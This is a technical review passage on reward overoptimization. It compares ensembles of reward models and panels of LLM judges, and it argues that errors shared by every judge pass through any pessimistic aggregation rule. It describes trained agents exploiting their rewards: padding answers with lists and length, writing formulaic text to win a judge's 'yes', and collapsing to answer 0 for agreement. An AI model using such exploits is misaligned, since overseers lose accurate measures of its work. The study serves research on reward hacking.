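The ensemble members' disagreement during training fits this pattern. On noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the agent trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. That rule penalizes variance directly, so the smaller increase is expected. The gold scores are the evidence that the penalty also kept the agent away from bad answers.

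In this experiment, though, an error is a difference from the gold model's scores. The gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so any bad behaviour it scored highly would have counted as an improvement. Randomly flipped labels are also a mild kind of noise, because they do not push all five reward models towards the same feature, as a bias common to human raters would.

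One sample prompt, a request for the closest airport to Seattle, shows what such a test can miss. After reinforcement learning on a single reward model, the agent wrote a long reply that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The two agents trained on pessimistic scores dropped most of the repetition, but one placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. Coste and colleagues nevertheless describe the pessimistic methods' samples as strong.

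### Ensembles trained on human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted ensemble members that differed more from one another, so they varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for helpful dialogue. The third task was to write news summaries that are factually consistent with the article.

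The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores diverged under optimization. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Reward models with the same pretraining scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and those with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Models that share their pretraining therefore also share some of the overestimate, and an ensemble of them will not detect that shared part.

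The researchers then built ensembles of five, either with different pretraining or with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds. A larger T5 reward model judged how often the chosen answer beat one from the starting agent. For the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rates in per cent were:

| Rule | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining |
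|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |

These results are for best-of-64 on summaries and best-of-32 on dialogue. A single reward model averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. Every ensemble beat the single model, and using members with different pretraining helped under every rule. Pessimism did not help here, since the mean came first in all four columns. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally inferior to the other rules. The exception was summarization with the smallest reward models, where the ensemble with different pretraining won 72.7% with the minimum and 72.1% with the mean. Caution may help more when the individual reward models are worse.

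Selecting from 64 answers is also fairly gentle. Reinforcement learning moved the agents much further, and some of them got worse as the training score improved. For dialogue with the smallest reward models, the larger T5 model gave these average scores under two weights of the KL penalty:

| Score used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
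| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Halving the penalty worsened every result, but far less for the ensemble that took a plain mean of reward models with different pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped the less diverse ensemble slightly but hurt the more diverse one. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensemble with different pretraining was still improving at a penalty weight of 0.01, while the single reward model had begun to decline.

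The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data, to compare the answers. Its comparisons also favored the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

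### Errors that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the trained agents' outputs and found five habits that far exceeded anything in the training data. They tracked each habit in agents trained on individual 770-million-parameter reward models and in an agent trained on the mean score of five such models with different pretraining.

In dialogue, the agent began to format its answers as lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After reinforcement learning, they made up about 50% of the agent's answers when it was trained against the ensemble, and also when it was trained against any one of three of the ensemble's five members. The raters had shown no clear preference for lists, so the reward models seem to have developed one by generalizing in a similar way.

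When the agent was trained against the ensemble, its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they copied from the post. In this case there was a hint of both changes in the preference data, since the summaries people preferred were slightly longer and copied slightly more than the ones they rejected. But the trained agent's summaries were much longer than either kind.

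Training for factual consistency produced shorter news summaries that left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded this shortcut, and on this task ensembles barely improved on single reward models, whether or not their members' pretraining differed.

Because these agents trained on the mean, the experiment doesn't directly test whether a pessimistic score would have stopped them. It might have helped somewhat with lists, because two of the five members did not drive the share up to 50% on their own. It is less likely to have helped with length. Each member on its own led to much longer summaries, so even the lowest of the five scores would probably have gone up with length.

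### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The most important difference between the two studies is the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models to imitate a neural network, then measured success by that same network's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people, whose reasons for preferring an answer are harder to infer from the text. When the data leave those reasons unclear, several reward models can learn the same wrong substitute, such as length.

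The studies also tested for failure in different ways. Coste and colleagues looked for a fall in the gold score. By a similar test, the ensembles with different pretraining also did well, because the larger T5 model's scores for them fell only with the smallest reward models. Much of the evidence of failure came from PaLM 2 and from reading the outputs. If a gold model scored lists as highly as the reward models did, a rise in lists from 8% to 50% would count as an improvement.

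Two differences in method probably widened the gap. First, Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on the starting agent's own answers, so the agent's early answers resembled the training data. In the dialogue task, people compared answers from another, much larger language model. Second, Coste and colleagues plotted scores over the course of a training run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate agent at each KL weight until it had roughly stopped improving. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an agent partway through a run may not yet have found the highest score available at its distance from the starting agent.

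The findings are compatible because pessimism worked well on errors that differed between reward models, and most of the errors in the experiment by Coste and colleagues were of that kind. Neither study shows a pessimistic score preventing an exploit that every model in the ensemble rewards.

### Cheaper ensembles and other penalties

Five separate reward models take five times the memory of one, and most developers can't do five separate pretraining runs. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear output layers on a single shared language model and used the lowest of the three scores. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter agent, this reached about the same gold score as the minimum of three separate reward models. Both methods avoided the rise and fall in gold score that the researchers saw with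 a single reward model. The shared version also needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

Putting three output layers on one network to save resources may do more harm than this test could show. The gold model was a larger model from the same family as the reward models, so the test could miss errors they shared. The results on pretraining suggest that such errors matter, and three output layers on one network can differ even less from one another than separately fine-tuned copies of it.

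Yu and colleagues dispensed with the ensemble. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its squared prediction error as the penalty, since the network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers. The agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the tests had known correct answers, so no gold model was involved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell as n grew. At n = 512, the accuracies in per cent were:

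| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly limited the damage, even on the second and third tests, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K. The result is less impressive as a defence of the reward model, however, because the last column shows that the penalty alone worked better than the combination on two of the three tests. Using the penalty alone means picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model. That answer is probably correct when an agent usually gets a problem right, but this rule would reject an unusually good essay as well as an exploit, because both are atypical.

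The penalty can also act on how far the agent moves. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplied each answer's KL penalty by the variance of its score, so that an agent can move freely towards answers with reliable scores but not towards doubtful ones. In theory, the best agent under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / (β × variance))

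where β sets the strength of the penalty. In a toy problem with three options, an agent that ignored the variance ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, against 0.15% for one that used it.

For each combination of language model and judge, the researchers then trained 80 agents that took the variance into account and 80 that did not. The largest agent had 7 billion parameters. The variance-aware agents' true scores consistently varied less. In one combination, ten reward models scored a small agent and a separate reward model provided the true scores. In the others, an LLM judge gave each text a range of plausible scores and the researchers treated the midpoint as the true score, so those tests could not detect errors in the judge's midpoint.

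The lower variance may also partly reflect a stronger KL penalty overall, since an agent that hardly changes will have steady scores. The ordinary agents' penalty had a weight of 1. If a judge gives a range 20 points wide, the variance is 20²/12, or about 33, so the variance-aware agent's penalty would be about 33 times as strong.

*Pessimism's Paradox* used a larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, but trained it on the mean of three reward models, so it did not test a pessimistic score. Its measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the earlier training on fixed data became more conservative, though three settings are weak evidence. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes the agent's outputs less varied, but the measured randomness of the outputs was nearly the same in all three settings. In one run, the gap between the training score and true performance reached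 about minus three million, probably because the formula divides by a starting accuracy close to zero.

### Panels of LLM judges

Language models with different developers and training data should make a more diverse ensemble than copies of one reward model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such an ensemble on GSM8K. Their method gives a judge the problem and the agent's solution, but not the correct answer, and asks whether the agent's answer is correct. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to "yes".

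At first, a 4-billion-parameter agent acting as its own judge improved its accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The agent had learned to write formulaic text that got a "yes" from the judge. It repeated its final answer many times, or asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

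They then used four judges (the agent itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families) and averaged their log probabilities. The reward curve became smoother, but the collapse still happened. The agent found similar empty patterns that most of the judges accepted.

This was an average, not a pessimistic score, though averaging logarithms already gives extra weight to a dissenter. If three judges put the probability of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth at 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, the average of the logarithms corresponds to 31%, and the minimum is 1%. Rentschler and Roberts did not try the minimum. It might have delayed or prevented the collapse, since they report only that most judges accepted the patterns.

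Including the true answer in 10% of the judge's prompts kept accuracy stable throughout the longer training run. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

### Agreement among the agent's own answers

Some training methods reward an agent for agreeing with itself instead of using a separate judge. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the agent answers each problem 16 times. The most common final answer counts as correct, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1.

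With a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions, this brought temporary gains, then a collapse after about 500 steps. Rahman and colleagues print two of the model's outputs from step 846, one about a sugar solution and one about a moment of inertia. In both, the model reaches the correct result in its reasoning but then gives 0 as its final answer. Every sampled answer to each problem was 0, so the reward was perfect. The model had learned to give the same answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement.

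A majority vote is not a pessimistic rule either, but a stricter rule would not have caught this. A model that always answers 0 would earn the reward every time even if all 16 answers had to match. The votes are samples from the agent being trained, so training changes all of them together. An ensemble of frozen reward models does not have this particular weakness.

Rewarding agreement can also reinforce mistakes even if the agent doesn't give the same answer to every question. Suppose the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. If an agent gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, the wrong answer earns 0.4 and the right one 0.3. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which increases its reward further. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initially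 most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on competition maths came to agree with itself much faster than one trained on the true answers, but the extra agreement did not make it more accurate.

The outcome depends on how good the model is before training. Rahman and colleagues found that a smaller model with specialized maths pretraining improved under majority voting and stayed stable on maths, presumably because its most common answer was right often enough. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when such training works as an unsettled question.

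One proposed remedy is to give rare answers a bonus so that the agent keeps producing alternatives. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that a bonus of fixed size prevents collapse if developers add it before a common training algorithm rescales the rewards, but not if they add it afterwards. Timing during training also matters, because if the majority answer is wrong, a correct answer can disappear from the agent's samples early on. After that, even a perfect checker could not find a correct answer among them.

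## Why agreement between models cannot rule out a shared error

In the experiments above, agents kept some habits, such as writing at great length, because every ensemble member rewarded them. Combining the scores more cautiously would not correct this, since cautious rules depend on differences between the scores, and an error that all the models share leaves those differences unchanged.

### A shared error passes through every rule

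The score that model i gives to an answer has three parts:

rᵢ = q + s + uᵢ

Here q is the answer's real quality, s is the shared error and uᵢ is the model's individual error. Suppose s rises by c points for one answer and nothing else changes. Every model's score for that answer then rises by c, and so does every combined score:

- The mean rises by c.
- The minimum rises by c, because the same model still gives the lowest score.
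- A lower confidence bound rises by c. The gaps between the scores stay the same, so the penalty for spread does too, and only the mean moves.
- The entropic score of Hahami and colleagues rises by c, because −β log E[exp(−(r + c)/β)] = c − β log E[exp(−r/β)].

Medians, quantiles and tail averages behave the same way. In finance, this property is called translation invariance and is desirable, because adding a guaranteed payment of c to a risky investment should raise its value by exactly c. Here c is the shared error, and every rule includes all of it in the final score.

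In the earlier example, the ten models disagreed about answer A and all scored answer B 1. Suppose there is also an answer C (unrelated to the one in the flattery example) that all ten models score 2.5. Its true worth is −1, so the models share an error of 3.5 points. Because they agree on C, there is no spread to penalize, and every rule scores it 2.5. No rule gives A more than 2, so every rule picks C, however much caution the developer has chosen.

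Slight disagreement between the models about C would hardly help. If C's scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, a lower confidence bound would have to subtract more than 15 standard deviations to put C below B. Subtracting 15 standard deviations would also take 7.5 points off any answer whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.5.

As with a single judge, an error does harm only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. The argument also covers only rules that use the scores alone. A distance penalty depends on the answer itself, so it could lower C's score if C were unusual.

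### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the judges' error shows up as disagreement. Suppose there are J judges, each with an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean score's error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

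variance of the mean's error = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Its expected value is

expected disagreement = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

The two quantities add up to σ². The part of the error that shows up as disagreement is therefore exactly the part that averaging removes, and the part that remains in the mean causes no disagreement. (This assumes the scores are on a common scale.)

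With four judges, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the mean's error has a variance of 0.625 and the expected disagreement is 0.375. Four independent judges would bring the variance down to 0.25. The effective number of judges, meaning how many independent ones would give the same variance, is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which is 1.6 here. A hundred such judges would be worth 1.98, and no number of them would be worth more than 2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the same formula for panels of LLM judges. They caution that it measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

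The amount of disagreement also gives no indication of how large the shared error is. These three panels of four judges have the same expected disagreement:

| Variance of individual errors | Variance of shared error | Correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 4.625 |

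A developer cannot determine ρ from the scores alone, because ρ is a correlation between errors, and calculating an error requires knowing the true quality.

### Two explanations for the same scores

More judges or a cleverer statistic cannot solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove it by taking any set of scores and constructing a second explanation for it. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each answer, add it to the quality and subtract it from the shared error:

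(q + h) + (s − h) + uᵢ = q + s + uᵢ

All ten models give answer C a score of 2.5. This could be because C is worth 2.5 and the models are right, or because C is worth −1 and every model overrates it by 3.5 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them, including how much the models agree, is the same too.

Knowing that the judges are right on average would not help, because the proof still works if h must average zero over the agent's answers. For example, if C is one answer in a hundred, h can be 3.5 for C and about −0.035 for each of the others. The judges are then unbiased under both explanations, but C is the best answer under one and a very bad answer under the other.

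To choose between the explanations, a developer needs either outside information about quality or an assumption about how errors arise. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab test, assumes a particular statistical structure for quality and the judges' shared biases, so it can estimate both without correct labels. If the real biases have a different structure, its estimates can be wrong, and the scores alone may not reveal the error.

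### How much overrating selection can cause

The variance of the mean's error also limits how much best-of-n can overrate the answer it picks. Afrin and Shihab assume that this error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The overrating of the chosen answer cannot exceed the largest error among the n candidates. For any positive number t, the expected value of that largest error is at most (log n)/t + tv/2, where v is the variance of the mean's error in the normal case. The value of t that makes this smallest gives

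expected overrating ≤ √(2v log n)

For 32 candidates and judges with σ = 1, the bound compares with the exact expected largest error, if the errors are normal and independent between answers, as follows:

| Panel | v | Bound | Expected largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 2.07 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.46 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.03 |

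Four independent judges therefore protect better than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The bound rises slowly with the number of candidates. For the four correlated judges, it goes from 2.08 with 32 candidates to 2.94 with 1,024.

The bound on the loss in real quality relative to the best answer is twice as large, because the judges may underrate the best answer as well as overrate the chosen one. Afrin and Shihab checked these bounds in 120 simulated settings with 50,000 prompts each, and no average exceeded them. The simulated errors were normally distributed by design, so the check confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real judges behave.

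The errors that matter most can also have little effect on the variance. A shared error of 3.5 points on one answer in 10,000 adds only about 0.001 to the variance, yet it can decide the outcome once the search is wide enough to find that answer. Afrin and Shihab warn that a bound calculated from a measured variance can be far too optimistic if the errors have heavy tails.

### Two outside measurements of quality

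Measuring a shared error requires an anchor, meaning an estimate of quality from outside the ensemble. Researchers often use a stronger judge's score as the anchor, subtract it from each ensemble member's score, and treat the difference as that member's error. But the anchor has errors too, and subtracting it puts them into every difference.

For example, suppose four judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the anchor's error also has a variance of 1. Each judge's apparent error then has a variance of 2, half of which comes from the anchor. The judges' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5 even though they are independent. The anchor's error doesn't affect the disagreement between judges, because it cancels when they are compared with one another.

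Afrin and Shihab correct for this with a second anchor. For each answer, they calculate the error of the mean score relative to each anchor and multiply the two results. If e is the true error of the mean score and η₁ and η₂ are the anchors' errors, the product is

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If all three errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms also average zero, so the average of the products is the true variance. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the anchor's noise increased, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

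The correction depends on the anchors being independent of each other and of the ensemble. An error that only the two anchors share makes the judges look worse than they are. An error that even one anchor shares with the judges is more dangerous because it makes the judges look better than they are. If the first anchor makes the same shared error as the four correlated judges above, that error cancels out of the first factor, and the estimate falls from 0.625 to 0.125, the figure for a panel with no shared error.

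Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge. Two language models are a doubtful pair, even if they come from different developers. In the researchers' comparison, scores from reward models built on Llama and Mistral had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, where developers most need models of human judgment, the measured loss from choosing by the ensemble's score was 4.0 according to one anchor and 7.3 according to the other.

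### A small test with real judges

Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining scores on maths problems, which have exact answers. Their five judges were reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems from GSM8K. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the rules, 80 to estimate a guaranteed limit on error and 120 for the final test. A solution's quality was 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not.

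With all five judges and all 32 solutions, the rules chose a correct solution this often:

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 | 7.5% |
| CARE | 11 | 9.2% |
| Mean | 12 | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 13 | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to minimize the variance of the error | 13 | 10.8% |

No rule did clearly better than the plain mean. The minimum and the disagreement penalty each beat it by one problem, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from 1.7 points worse to 4.2 points better. Using five judges instead of one gained 2.8 points, averaged over all the single judges, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

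Selecting solutions by the mean score also led to less overrating than selecting them by the best single judge's score. Selecting by the minimum score or with the disagreement penalty led to more overrating than using the mean, relative to each method's scores for ordinary solutions. This fits the theory, since averaging cancels the judges' individual errors and a penalty for disagreement cannot remove shared ones.

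These results are weak evidence about larger systems. The language model got only 3% of its solutions right, and just 44 of the 120 test problems had any correct solution to choose, so a rule much better than the mean at avoiding exploits could have gone unnoticed. The test also covered only one task and only selection among finished answers, with no training against the judges.

The guaranteed limit was too loose to be useful. It doesn't assume normally distributed errors, but it needs an estimate of the error's variance plus a margin for sampling error. Afrin and Shihab estimated the variance from 80 pairs of solutions, using the answer key as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The median estimate was 0.017, but the margin was about 0.61, so all 855 limits they calculated equalled the largest value the scoring scale allows. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root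 of the number of pairs, so it would take about 100,000 pairs to reduce it to the size of the estimate.

### When disagreement can still help

The proof doesn't rule out using disagreement as a warning sign. Models may make their shared errors mainly on unfamiliar answers, where their individual errors are also large. A penalty for disagreement would then lower the scores of the answers with shared errors, even though it doesn't measure those errors. Suppose the ten scores for answer C still averaged 2.5 but had a standard deviation of 1.2, like those for A. Subtracting one standard deviation would leave C at 1.3, still above B's score. Subtracting two would lower C to 0.1, and the rule would pick B.

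*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts a walking robot's movements through five output layers, which share most of their parameters. For predictions one step ahead, the squared error was 174 times as large as the disagreement between the five predictions implied, which suggests that they shared most of the error. Disagreement was still a good guide to where the errors were large, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. Part of this correlation arose because both grow as a simulation runs, but it was still 0.42 after Singh controlled for that.

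However, disagreement was a poor guide to the size of the error. The standard deviation had to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 after 100 steps to cover 68% of the real outcomes, as a calibrated estimate would. A developer can choose a penalty weight that corrects for a constant factor, but no single weight fits both cases. Similarly, a penalty tuned on a human model's familiar answers could be much too small for unfamiliar ones.

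Language models show a similar link between disagreement and error on exam questions. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how probable the answer was under a second model. When they paired wrong and right answers at random on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the second model assigned the wrong answer a lower probability about 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time.

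Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, explains why agreement can be informative even when models tend to fail on the same questions. In Liu's model, hard questions cause errors in all the models at once, but the wrong answers often differ. The models give the same wrong answer only if they all fall for the same misconception:

P(all M models give the same wrong answer) = P(all M are wrong) × wᴹ

where w is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. With four models, an average accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of 0.5, all four are wrong on about 12% of questions. If w is one half, they agree on a wrong answer on only 0.8%. In Liu's tests, the measured share was 3.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

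This protection is weaker when models judge an answer instead of producing their own. A judge that decides only whether an answer is acceptable can be wrong about a bad answer in just one way, by accepting it. So w is 1, and in the same example all four judges would agree on the wrong verdict 12% of the time.

### What data would show the link

Disagreement between models seems to offer a way to estimate their error rate without labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) showed that if an ensemble is calibrated, the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree equals their average error rate. Suppose 70% of an ensemble's members choose one of two labels, and that label is right 70% of the time. The probability that two random members disagree is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, and a random member is wrong with the same probability.

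However, calibration already rules out most of the problem, because a calibrated ensemble has to be right when all its members agree. An ensemble with shared errors of this kind is therefore not calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more.

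Evidence for the link therefore has to include an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting each answer's disagreement against its error, as measured by an independent anchor, and looking for answers like C, with low disagreement and high error. They also suggest splitting the results by task, length and initial score, since disagreement may just reflect something simpler, such as answer length.

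A plot of disagreement against error should use the error of the ensemble's mean score. A single member's error includes its individual part, which is linked to disagreement even if the shared error is not. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of language models, compares the ensemble's variance with the squared error of its mean. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not give a correlation of 1, because the error on any one answer is partly due to chance. If the errors are normal with exactly the predicted variance, the correlation cannot exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58, so a modest correlation does not prove that disagreement is useless. Squared error also treats underrating and overrating alike, so a test of protection against exploits should measure overrating separately.

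### How optimization can break the link

Even if agreement between models predicts accuracy on ordinary answers, it may stop doing so once an agent trains against a score that penalizes disagreement, because the answers that all the models overrate then score highest.

Suppose 1% of an agent's answers are exploits that all the judges overrate. Nine in ten of these also cause so much disagreement that the penalty rules them out, but the rest cause none. On ordinary answers, disagreement looks like an excellent detector because it catches 90% of exploits. If an exploit wins whenever the penalty misses it, the chance that best-of-n picks one is:

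| Candidates | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The penalty helps when selection is mild, but it only delays the failure. Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because once the agent finds an exploit that the penalty misses, training makes such exploits more common among its answers. The 90% detection rate then no longer applies.

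Eisenstein et al. and Rentschler and Roberts both trained agents on averaged scores. The agents found errors that many of the models shared, even though no disagreement penalty pushed them towards such errors.

Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given the search's history. They note that repeated training can violate this condition by moving the agent towards answers for which the judges are no longer calibrated. A pre-training plot of disagreement against error can therefore become outdated. Developers would have to redo the plot on the agent's new answers as training continues, using new outside measurements of quality each time.

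## How much error human models share, and where it comes from

Researchers cannot detect a shared error from scores alone, but they can count shared errors on questions with known answers. Several groups have done this with panels of language models, recording how often the models get the same questions wrong.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

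The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need an answer key to identify the best judge.

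Agreement was still informative. The judges were right on 290 of the 319 items where they were unanimous, or 90.9%, compared with 63.1% when they disagreed. But unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, and the rate would have been only about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

Some items are hard for everyone, which makes errors coincide even if judges are otherwise independent. Kohli simulated independent judges that erred as often as the real ones at each of three levels of difficulty. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, so difficulty explained little of the shortfall. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not match what language models find hard.

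Many of the 51 joint failures were also debatable. Thirty-six came from the third of items that divided people most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent ones.

Kohli also reports an effective number of 5.79 for people, higher than for language models. This shows that people seldom depart from their own majority together, which is weaker than showing that their errors about the truth are independent. The majority of the same labels defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. Kohli also drew ten labels for each item at random from the pooled hundred instead of using a real panel, which hides habits that particular annotators share. At the same correlation, nine labels would give an effective number of about 5.5.

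### Stronger judges and mixed panels

Hossain and colleagues tested newer judges on pairs of answers from a later version of RewardBench. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each 91–93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, two judges would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

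| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Kohli | The same 9 judges, RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight judges | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those 3 and 3 Gemini judges | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
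| Hossain and colleagues | Those 6 and the 5 open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority vote. A panel of poor judges can make errors that overlap very little.

Mixing strong (frontier) and weak (open-weight) judges raises the effective number of judges because their errors have a correlation of only 0.07. At the panels' average accuracies, an open-weight judge is wrong on about 34% of all pairs and about 43% of the pairs that a frontier judge gets wrong. It would therefore disagree with more than half of the frontier judge's mistakes, but also with about a third of its correct verdicts.

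Kohli avoided the later version of RewardBench because language models helped label some of its categories. If those labels are wrong, judges that resemble the labelling models can appear more accurate than they are, and correct judges can appear to share an error.

Overlapping errors also make comparisons between agents look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared two statistical tests on sets of 100 answer pairs, with ten votes on each pair. One test treated all 1,000 votes in a set as separate evidence, and the other treated each pair as one observation. In 28% of the sets from one category of questions, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not.

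Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models checking facts, maths solutions, code and truthfulness. They measured latent correlation, which assumes that each vote reflects a hidden continuous score and correlates those scores. It is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table. The latent correlation averaged about 0.6 among open-weight models from different families. When they sampled one model repeatedly, the median was 1.00, so the extra votes added almost nothing.

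With equally accurate judges and a latent correlation of ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a floor as the panel grows:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each judge's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the floor is about 14%. An unlimited panel would therefore remove less than a third of a single judge's 20% error rate.

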